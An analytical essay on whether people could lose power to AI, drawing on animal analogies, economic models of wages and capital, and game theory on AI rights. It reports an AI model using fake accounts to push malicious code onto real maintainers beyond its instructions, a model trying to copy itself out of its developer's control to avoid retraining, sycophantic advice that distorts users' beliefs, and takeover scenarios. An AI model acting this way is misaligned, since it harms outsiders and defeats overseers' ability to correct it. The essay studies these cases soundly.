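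Horse numbers had recovered to about 6.7 million by 2023, a quarter of the peak. Part of the recovery may be due to a change in counting, because the older figures covered only animals on farms. Americans now keep most of their horses for riding, sport or company, and these animals probably live better than the average plough horse did. If the country's human population fell to a quarter of its present size, the loss would be enormous but far from extinction, leaving about 85 million people, as many as in 1906.

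The comparison with horses is weakest in how their numbers fell. Owners decided how many foals to breed, and once they had tractors they bred fewer and sent many working animals to slaughter, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. But birth rates in some rich countries are already far below the level that keeps a population stable (South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023). A government that needs workers and soldiers has a reason to try to raise birth rates, but one that relied on machines would have less reason. Its population could shrink a great deal without anyone deliberately harming people.

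### Farm animals, which are still useful

Chickens, pigs and cattle have remained useful to people. People slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and the great majority are chickens. Livestock now outweigh the world's wild mammals by more than ten to one. Their usefulness has made these species numerous, but most of the animals live badly. A typical meat chicken spends about six weeks in a crowded shed before slaughter, and breeders have made it grow so fast that its legs often fail.

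Farmers need their animals, but this gives them a reason to provide only the care that affects output. A farmer vaccinates hens because dead hens lay no eggs, but giving them more space costs money and adds little to production. Workers have benefited more from being needed, largely because they can quit, strike or move to another employer. Staying useful to AIs for a while, for example as cheap labor before good robots existed, would not guarantee people decent treatment unless they could still refuse to work.

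Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to industrially farmed cattle. The comparison illustrates powerlessness well, since cattle live in an economy they neither steer nor understand. They can be harmed without anyone in that economy wishing them harm. Kulveit and colleagues write that markets in general have no built-in ethical prohibitions. A supermarket that buys cheap beef is only doing what its customers reward.

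The comparison is less useful for predicting how AIs would treat people. Cattle suffer because people want something from their bodies, while the pessimist assumes that AIs will want nothing from people. An economy of AIs that didn't use people for food or labor would have no obvious reason to confine them the way farm animals are confined.

### Pets and protected species

People treat some animals well for no practical reason. Americans have roughly 160 million cats and dogs and spend about $150 billion a year on their pets. American animal shelters killed many millions of cats and dogs a year in the 1970s and now kill about 600,000. Affection explains much of the decline, since the animals gained no power over that period.

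Even the treatment of animals that people love depends on their owners' tastes. Owners decide what a dog eats, whether it breeds and when it dies. Many bulldogs struggle to breathe because people like flat faces and breed dogs to have them. Affection also depends little on an animal's abilities. Pigs seem to be about as clever as dogs, but people who would never hurt a dog eat pork. The United States slaughters about 10 billion land animals a year, some 60 times the number of its cats and dogs, so the animals people love are a small minority.

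Concern for wild species has protected them best when people had to give up little. In 1963 the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles. By 2019 it had more than 71,000, after the government banned the pesticide DDT and restricted hunting. Farmers could use other pesticides, so they gave up fairly little to save the eagle. Species that live on land people want for farming have done much worse, usually without anyone intending to harm them.

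After a loss of control, people's situation may most closely resemble that of these wild animals. AIs might have no use for people and not dislike them, yet want the land and energy people need to stay alive. The result would be what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

### Would AIs care more for people than people do for animals?

AIs learn from human writing, which gives people one advantage over animals. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that this may leave AIs with just enough concern for humanity to spare it. He expects people to survive and live comfortably, but to permanently lose both the use of nearly all the universe's resources and any say over them.

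In Nesov's account, animals fare badly for two reasons. People drive species towards extinction when preserving them is difficult, because someone has to notice the danger, many people have to cooperate, and they have to put up with any damage the animals may do. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them. Neither reason would apply to a mature superintelligence, he argues, because it would have no use for people and would be so far ahead of them that keeping them safe and comfortable would take only a tiny part of its resources.

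AIs would still need some reason to keep people alive. Nesov suggests that people would probably not let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk. AIs might care about as much for people, either because they learned from human texts or because developers' attempts to align them partly worked. He adds that AIs must be able to stop their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting. If they can, even weak concern for people could last indefinitely.

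This is a better argument than an appeal to the kindness of AIs, because it requires so little. It also explains why factory farming is a poor guide to the far future. But Nesov accepts that AIs could do terrible harm earlier, while they lack an overwhelming advantage and people can still obstruct them or be useful to them. People are more likely to be treated like farm animals or evicted in that period than later.

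One of several objections from commenters on the essay was that the outcome is a fragile balance. If AIs valued people slightly less than whatever else they could do with the same resources, people would die out. If AIs valued people rather more, they would share real power with them. Nesov's outcome requires a level of concern between the two, and the width of that range depends mostly on how much AIs would have to give up to spare humanity.

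Another commenter pointed to how humans have treated Indigenous peoples and species that nobody cared about enough to save. If AIs learn from texts written by people who behaved like this, it is not obvious why the AIs should behave better. A third commenter replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that AIs could preserve humanity by spending a similar fraction of their resources. The critic agreed, but added that people would not get to choose what sort of existence the AIs preserved.

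Conservationists are mostly concerned with species, and will kill individual animals to save a species. Nesov concedes in the comments that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve "the future of humanity" by his definition, but few people would regard it as protection.

### Small differences that grow

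Concern could also exist at first and later disappear or change, perhaps through reflection. Some philosophers who began by caring about animals have concluded that most wild animals suffer so much that it would be better if fewer were born. An AI that began with mild goodwill towards people might reach an equally unwelcome conclusion about them. Reflection can also widen concern, and most societies now treat cruelty to animals as a more serious wrong than they did two centuries ago. But the number of farmed animals has risen tenfold over the last 60 years.

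Nesov hopes that the first AGIs will see this danger and hold back from building superintelligence until they know how to keep its values stable. One of his commenters doubts they will, because people are often attached to their values, but an AI might not be and might prefer to hand over to something smarter. If so, each generation of AIs could pass on slightly less concern for people than it received, without any generation deciding to abandon them.

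Competition might have a similar effect even if no AI ever changed its mind. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal, but one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9% because it spends something on people. After 100 years the second group has 29% of the total, and after 500 years about 1%. These rates are illustrative, but any lasting gap would eventually leave the slower group with a tiny share.

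A falling share would not necessarily hurt people, though. The second group would be vastly richer after 500 years than at the start, and could look after people better than ever. People would be in danger if the first group could seize the second group's resources or outbid it for land and energy. So the argument from competition also depends on the claim that AIs will be unable to enforce property rights or agreements among themselves. Nesov assumes they will be able to, and nobody has good evidence either way.

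### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainers

Researchers can at least study whether current models show concern for people when that concern gets in the way of a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, did this by accident in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. After permitted methods failed, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept the code.

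The maintainers refused, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, and a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs.

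Mythos 5 had described the maintainers in its reasoning as part of the simulation. If it really believed this, the incident would be weak evidence about its concern for people. In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the run without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

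This did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 carried on in every run they observed. But when they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. Most of the other models they tested this way had a similar gap between answers and actions.

People have such gaps too. In a 2017 survey of US adults by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% supported a ban on factory farming, though only a small minority of Americans are vegetarian. A model trained on human writing might learn both people's stated ideals and their habit of finding excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and none for thinking he or she was real. They call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training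 rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks.

Telling the model not to attack worked much better than telling it who would suffer. When the researchers also added this instruction, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs. This is reassuring while people give the orders, but it does much less to answer Nesov's argument, because after a loss of control people could no longer rely on AI's obedience and would depend on its concern for them.

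Anthropic's replays give a more hopeful picture of the early stages. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real.

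The two sets of results are fairly consistent. AISI's replays began just as the model was about to submit the code, when it had already committed to the plan, and they changed the facts it saw without changing its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is a kind of "momentum", in which the model takes its earlier steps as a sign that someone has approved its course (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). So Mythos 5 did seem to have some concern for people, but that concern made a difference only if it entered the model's reasoning early.

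### Did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the original incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and recorded the reasons it gave when it held back.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
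| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

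Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. OpenAI's got worse, with rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing ability may partly explain such increases, since GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected to fail. A low rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than consideration for others. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated.

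Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, but AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Both explanations could be partly true. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave just as well outside one, but the experiments can't show whether it would.

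### How far these tests apply to later systems

The tests are good evidence that learning from human writing, even when followed by a leading company's alignment training, does not reliably make a model put people's interests ahead of its task. One counterexample, Mythos 5, is enough to show that such training does not guarantee this. The improvement in later Claude models suggests that developers can change this behaviour, or at least how models behave when they think someone is watching.

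But the tests don't bear very directly on Nesov's argument. In all of them, sparing people meant failing the task, so the maintainers were in roughly the position of farm animals, whose welfare gets in the way of something their keepers want. Nesov's argument requires only enough concern to spare people when they are not in the way and sparing them takes almost no resources. A model could fail AISI's test and still have that much concern. The incident is more relevant to the transition, when AIs would still be pursuing goals that people could obstruct.

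The tests also cover only cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence about how the models behave elsewhere. They add that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

For later systems, bad test results will probably be more informative than good ones. As models get better at recognising tests, behaving well in one will reveal less about how they behave elsewhere. An attack on someone the model has reason to think is real will still be a warning. No test of one model can measure whether concern for people would survive many generations of AIs designing their successors. Developers can repeat the tests on each new generation, but this protects people only while developers can still retrain or withdraw a model that fails.

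A more useful experiment would vary how much of its task a model has to give up in order to spare people, from almost nothing to complete failure. Researchers could then estimate how much a model will give up before it stops sparing people, and whether newer models will give up more than older ones. People will not give up much to spare animals. For many shoppers, the limit is roughly the extra price of a cage-free egg.

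## An economy in which AI does the work and people own the capital

Unlike animals, owners do not depend on anyone's concern. If AI did all the work but people still owned the companies, data centres and land, they could live on the profits as Victorian landowners lived on rent. This assumes that courts would go on enforcing property rights, which is far from certain. Even if they did, most people own very little, and those who own a lot might lose control of it.

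### Wages when AI can do any job

Capital is everything productive other than human work, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. The labour share is the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what AGI would do to both. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He starts from an equation for how much of any kind of work gets done:

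work done = human labour + (computing power used ÷ α)

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. It may be small for translating a letter and enormous for matching a good therapist, but with AGI it is finite for every job. Restrepo also assumes that total computing power grows without limit.

He then separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. AI eventually enters all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with demand. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while they cost less than the computing power that would replace them. Every wage therefore has a ceiling:

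highest wage = price of computing power × α

People still earn wages, because using computing power to do their jobs would take it away from other uses. But in the long run the ceiling on wages stops rising while output keeps growing with computing power, so wages fall towards zero as a share of GDP. If the economy had 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace every worker, wages could make up at most 1% of GDP. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but that nobody would miss them in a world with AGI, which means people would no longer be needed in the sense the pessimist's argument uses.

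The model does not predict when this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. By that measure, the computers could replace at most 100,000 brains. But software doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job, so α could be far lower than these estimates.

Restrepo also has a more hopeful result, that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so employers who wanted them for other work would have to pay them at least as much. This protects workers only as a group. Pay in a particular trade would still drop at once if AI suddenly learned the last task in it that only people could do.

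The proof also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Working horses lost out in roughly this way, when their work became worth less than their feed. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would rise even if it did not. But people who own no land would not collect those rents, so they could still end up worse off.

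The labour share in the United States fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The previous record low reported by Fortune (2026) was 53.8%, in the third quarter of 2025. The share was still falling in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.9%, according to FRED's *Business Sector* (2026). These official figures measure pay as a share of a sector's output, as FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) explains, so they are not directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Much of the decline came before today's AI existed, so it is weak evidence that Restrepo's prediction is coming true.

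### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend mainly on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers to run them. When the rich accumulated more machines, those workers became more valuable and wages rose. Robots that need no operators would remove this check on inequality.

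Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half owns 1%. Homes make up about half of poorer Americans' wealth, and an ordinary house would contribute almost nothing to an AI economy.

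Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising even from 0.95, partly because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors cannot buy their shares. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version, in which AI advisers help everyone earn about the same return. The distribution of wealth then stays roughly as it was when AI took over, but nobody can work their way up.

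Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier in one way and harder in another: governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, but investors could move their money faster. With a return of 5% a year, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. With a return of 100%, they would need less than a year. The economist Brian Albrecht complains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that their essay conflates several questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax, and asks which assumptions its conclusions need.

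Any such tax also requires a state that still responds to people without capital. Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power because they can destroy things, not only because the economy needs them. A worker who could engineer a virus, for example, could demand a share of the wealth. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies in a comment on their essay that such weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that feared this kind of blackmail would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to confine them. The comment is right about this, and threatening to use bioweapons seems a very poor way for people to secure a share of the wealth.

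### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In the future Trammell and Patel describe, most people have no economic power, but some still do. Davidson bases his objection to Kulveit and colleagues on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, and asks where the money will go instead. If AIs own nothing and work unpaid, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If AIs earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers and run more AIs, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

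Davidson says much the same about the state. He accepts that rulers who don't need their citizens' work may neglect them. But he cannot see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the big AI companies, would lose power themselves if they had honest superintelligent assistants. They would know what was coming, and they could keep agreements more easily because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly.

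Davidson therefore expects gradual disempowerment to end with a few people in charge, unless the AIs are misaligned. Everyone could lose power even if the AIs are aligned, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough and spent only a couple of days on them, so the estimate indicates little beyond which outcomes he thinks are more likely.

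Most people would have little power whether a few humans stayed in charge or AIs took over, but human rulers are more likely than AIs to want humanity to survive.

Other critics of the paper add that nobody has to organise a defence of human power, because every shareholder, board member and official wants to keep their own and will oppose arrangements that would take it away. They could ask an AI how to keep it even if they had stopped making other decisions themselves. One defender of the paper replied with a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AIs compete, and only the stronger survives the week. Team A tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expects team A to win, but expects its people to have lost control by then.

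The critic replies that team B's AIs can seek power exactly as team A's do and let their owners decide how to use what they gain. Keeping those owners alive takes very few resources, so team B has almost a 50% chance of winning if its AIs are aligned. It is at a real disadvantage only if they are not yet aligned. Suppose that either team could be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and that team B spends a month on alignment, which works half the time. Team B then finishes first in a third of all cases and wins with its people in charge in a sixth.

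The critic thinks a team would have to make this sacrifice only once, because aligned AIs would help align their successors, but the pessimist thinks every new generation of AI would require it again. After five races on the same terms, the chance that people would still be in charge would be less than 1 in 7,000.

The critic has the better argument if alignment is solved and easy to verify. But verifying it may take a lot of time and money every time, and owners who skip the checks will move faster. Even an obedient AI might offer its owner a successor that would outcompete rival owners but had a 10% chance of being misaligned. An owner who expected to lose otherwise might accept.

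### How AIs could come to own capital

Davidson's argument is strongest if AIs cannot own anything. The comment on Trammell and Patel's essay also disputes that assumption, and predicts that most capital will end up with AIs rather than with the heirs of today's rich. It relies on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about how landowning aristocracies lost their dominance. Millidge argues that existing owners never capture all the value that a growing economy creates. If 1% goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. He thinks owners usually keep less than half of the new value, and at 50% their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth also makes the rounds shorter.

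In the Industrial Revolution, however, the newcomers were people. New wealth reaches AIs only if someone lets them keep it, and Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let them. An owner can let AIs make money unsupervised and still own everything they earn. Millidge partly agrees, since he sees little commercial reason to build AIs that work for themselves. He expects such AIs to come from mistakes, hostile people or companies gradually allowing their AIs to do more.

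AIs could also direct capital that people still legally own. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations that bind themselves to spend slowly. If an AI ran such a trust under fixed instructions and reinvested almost everything, it would behave much like an AI that owned itself.

Many economic models assume that AIs won't own or consume anything. In these models, production ultimately serves human consumers, because companies pay their profits to people, who spend them. But an AI that bought computing power for purposes of its own would be a consumer too, and GDP could then grow without people getting any of the increase. The models also treat capital as things and labour as people. AI is hard to classify this way, because an owner can buy and copy it like a machine, while it learns and makes decisions like a worker. A similar difficulty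 arises with slave economies, where the law treated workers as property. These objections challenge the models' assumptions, but they don't show that AIs will own or consume anything.

### How fast a small AI share could grow

Suppose that people direct 99% of all wealth and AIs direct 1%. Both earn the same return, but people consume an extra 3% of their wealth each year, so AI wealth grows three percentage points faster. With continuous compounding, the time until the two shares are equal is:

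years = ln(99) ÷ gap in growth rates

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Dividing that by 0.03, for a gap of three percentage points, gives about 153 years, and a gap of ten points cuts this to about 46. The last column of the table assumes that both sides earn a 5% return and the gap is three points, so people's wealth grows by 2% a year.

| Years from now | People's share, 3% gap | People's share, 10% gap | People's wealth, as a multiple of today's |
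| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 98% | 89% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 96% | 40% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 83% | 0.4% | 7.4 |
| 200 | 20% | almost 0% | 55 |

At a gap of 3%, hardly anyone would notice for the first 50 years. People would also keep getting richer, and would have about 21 times their present wealth by the time AIs caught up. Millidge similarly expects almost everyone to live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. As with slower-growing groups of AIs, a smaller share would hurt people mainly if others could outbid them for land and energy or seize what they had.

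The gap in growth rates matters much more than the starting share. If AIs began with 0.01% of wealth, a hundredth as much, the crossover at a 3% gap would come after 307 years, only twice as late. Davidson has in mind the case where AIs begin with nothing and nobody ever gives them anything, so the crossover never comes. A working government could close the gap, for example with a yearly tax of 3% on wealth that AIs direct. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for rich people whose wealth would otherwise outgrow everyone else's, and the same rule could apply to AIs.

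Trammell and Patel's own reasoning implies that AIs would have a large advantage if the law ever allowed them to own property. They predict that wealth will go to whoever starts out richest, saves the most, takes the right amount of risk for long-term growth and can commit to keep doing so. People start out richer. But an AI could save more, because it has no children to feed and doesn't need to spend anything on comfort, and Trammell and Patel note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. So the prediction that heirs of today's rich will own nearly everything depends heavily on a legal rule that keeps AIs from owning property.

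### Owners who cannot judge their managers

Owning all the capital would not guarantee control of it. Millidge points out that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do and care more about it, since most shareholders spread their money over many firms. Shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses, but they rarely decide what a company does. An AI-run company might work too fast, and in markets too strange, for its owners to follow at all. So people could lose control of the economy long before they lost their majority of the shares.

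A reader of the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that strong alignment would remove the conflict between owners and managers. It would be as if eighteenth-century aristocrats had employed industrialists and workers who cared only about enriching their employers. People today usually do well out of shares in companies they don't understand, but they have auditors, courts and rival bidders to help keep managers honest. If AIs did all of those jobs too, owners would have no independent way to tell whether any of the AIs were aligned.

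An AI that faithfully gives people what they want could still change what they want. Parents can change a five-year-old's wishes without force, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new, and the law protects children from some kinds of influence for this reason. Adults might be similarly easy for a superintelligence to influence. The usual economic models miss this possibility too, because they treat preferences as fixed.

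Davidson expects people to resist exploitation by AI. He argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. As long as people have most of the money, their spending will also determine which films, ideas and AI companions succeed. But status may not be a good guide if the same AIs influence what people admire.

Davidson builds the strongest case he can for the other side and finds it more convincing than he expected, though he goes no further than "maybe this is plausible". He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the AIs for particular customers. None of the AIs wants power, but they are slightly misaligned. Companies gain customers by offering AIs that flatter users and play down long-term risks. People come to think it fair that AIs spend some resources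 on their own aims, even pointless ones. A shrinking minority still insists on truthful AIs.

### Do people notice when AI advice misleads them?

Davidson's main argument depends on powerful people wanting truthful advice and recognising it when they get it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence about ordinary users, based on an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

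They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort the user's view of reality, for example when the AI confirms a delusion. It could replace the user's moral judgment, as when the AI calls a partner "toxic" and the user accepts it. Or it could take over actions that should express the user's own values, as when someone sends a break-up message that the AI wrote word for word. Neither taking advice nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, counts as disempowerment in itself.

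One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it happened.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
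| Severe potential to distort moral judgments, or actions (each) | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of use. The AI rarely invented facts. More often it agreed with what users already suspected, and they built on its agreement.

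The exact rates are uncertain. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. With outcomes this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would outnumber the real cases. The study probably also missed some real cases, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back to tell it. It covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time.

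Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not identify the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of users leaving ratings may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

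The ratings are the most worrying result for Davidson's argument. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many had come to regret it. People apparently notice a bad outcome more readily than a false belief, so competition for satisfied customers may not produce truthful AI.

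Training may not correct this either. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how much people would like them. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how common such replies were.

Most of these users were asking about their private lives, where it can be hard to find out who was right. Someone who owns an AI-run company can at least check whether the dividends arrive. But the owner could not tell from the dividends whether the company was slowly gaining influence over the government, or whether its AIs were shaping what the owner wanted to do with the money.

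## Property and contract rights for AIs as a protection for people

Davidson's reply to the pessimists works best if AIs never own anything, but several other writers would let AIs own property, sign contracts and sue, mainly to keep people safe. AIs with something to lose would have a reason to preserve the legal system, which might then go on protecting people even when nobody needs them and they can no longer vote anyone out.

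Hanson's *Prefer law to values* was an early case for relying on shared laws. In one newer version of the argument, AIs would keep respecting those laws because they would profit from trading with people. In another, they would do so out of fear for their own property.

### Why each side would attack first

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it and the company can retrain or delete it at will. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company will want to switch. The AI can't pursue its goals once it has been deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Police, courts and perhaps the army would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable people in general, not only its owner.

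Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own aims. In each cell below, the first number is what the AIs get and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
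| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

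The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein admit that other games might describe the situation better. They also limit the argument to moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which would still take a risk by starting a war.

Some evidence suggests that AIs respond to this kind of pressure. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude 3 Opus learned that its developer planned to retrain it. In one setting, it tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35–80% of the time, versus 0.5% when it had no information about the retraining. The researchers had given it the opportunity, so the result is evidence of a motive to escape more than of an ability to do so.

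Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted would help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if AIs with this right obey while humans exploit them, the AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to attacking, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

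But this peace is fragile. If an unprovoked attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs enough to keep them obedient and still gain from exploiting them. The AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which together exceed the 3,999 available. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and would be tempted to, because they lose whatever the AIs gain from it.

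### How trade changes the game

Ordinary trade can be a prisoner's dilemma too. A buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller does best by taking the money without delivering. Courts solve this problem by making whoever cheats pay damages. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side earns 3 from an honest sale, while a side that cheats earns only 2 when there is a court.

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can keep making deals, while an attack would end the trading. If each side gains 3 from every deal, then after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, slightly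 more than an attack would have brought.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

If one side trades, the other now does best by trading as well. But if one side attacks, the other still does best by attacking, so war remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein recognise this. Peace therefore depends on how confident each side is that the other will choose it. If trade is worth V in total to each side, their payoffs imply that trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will trade is greater than:

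1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

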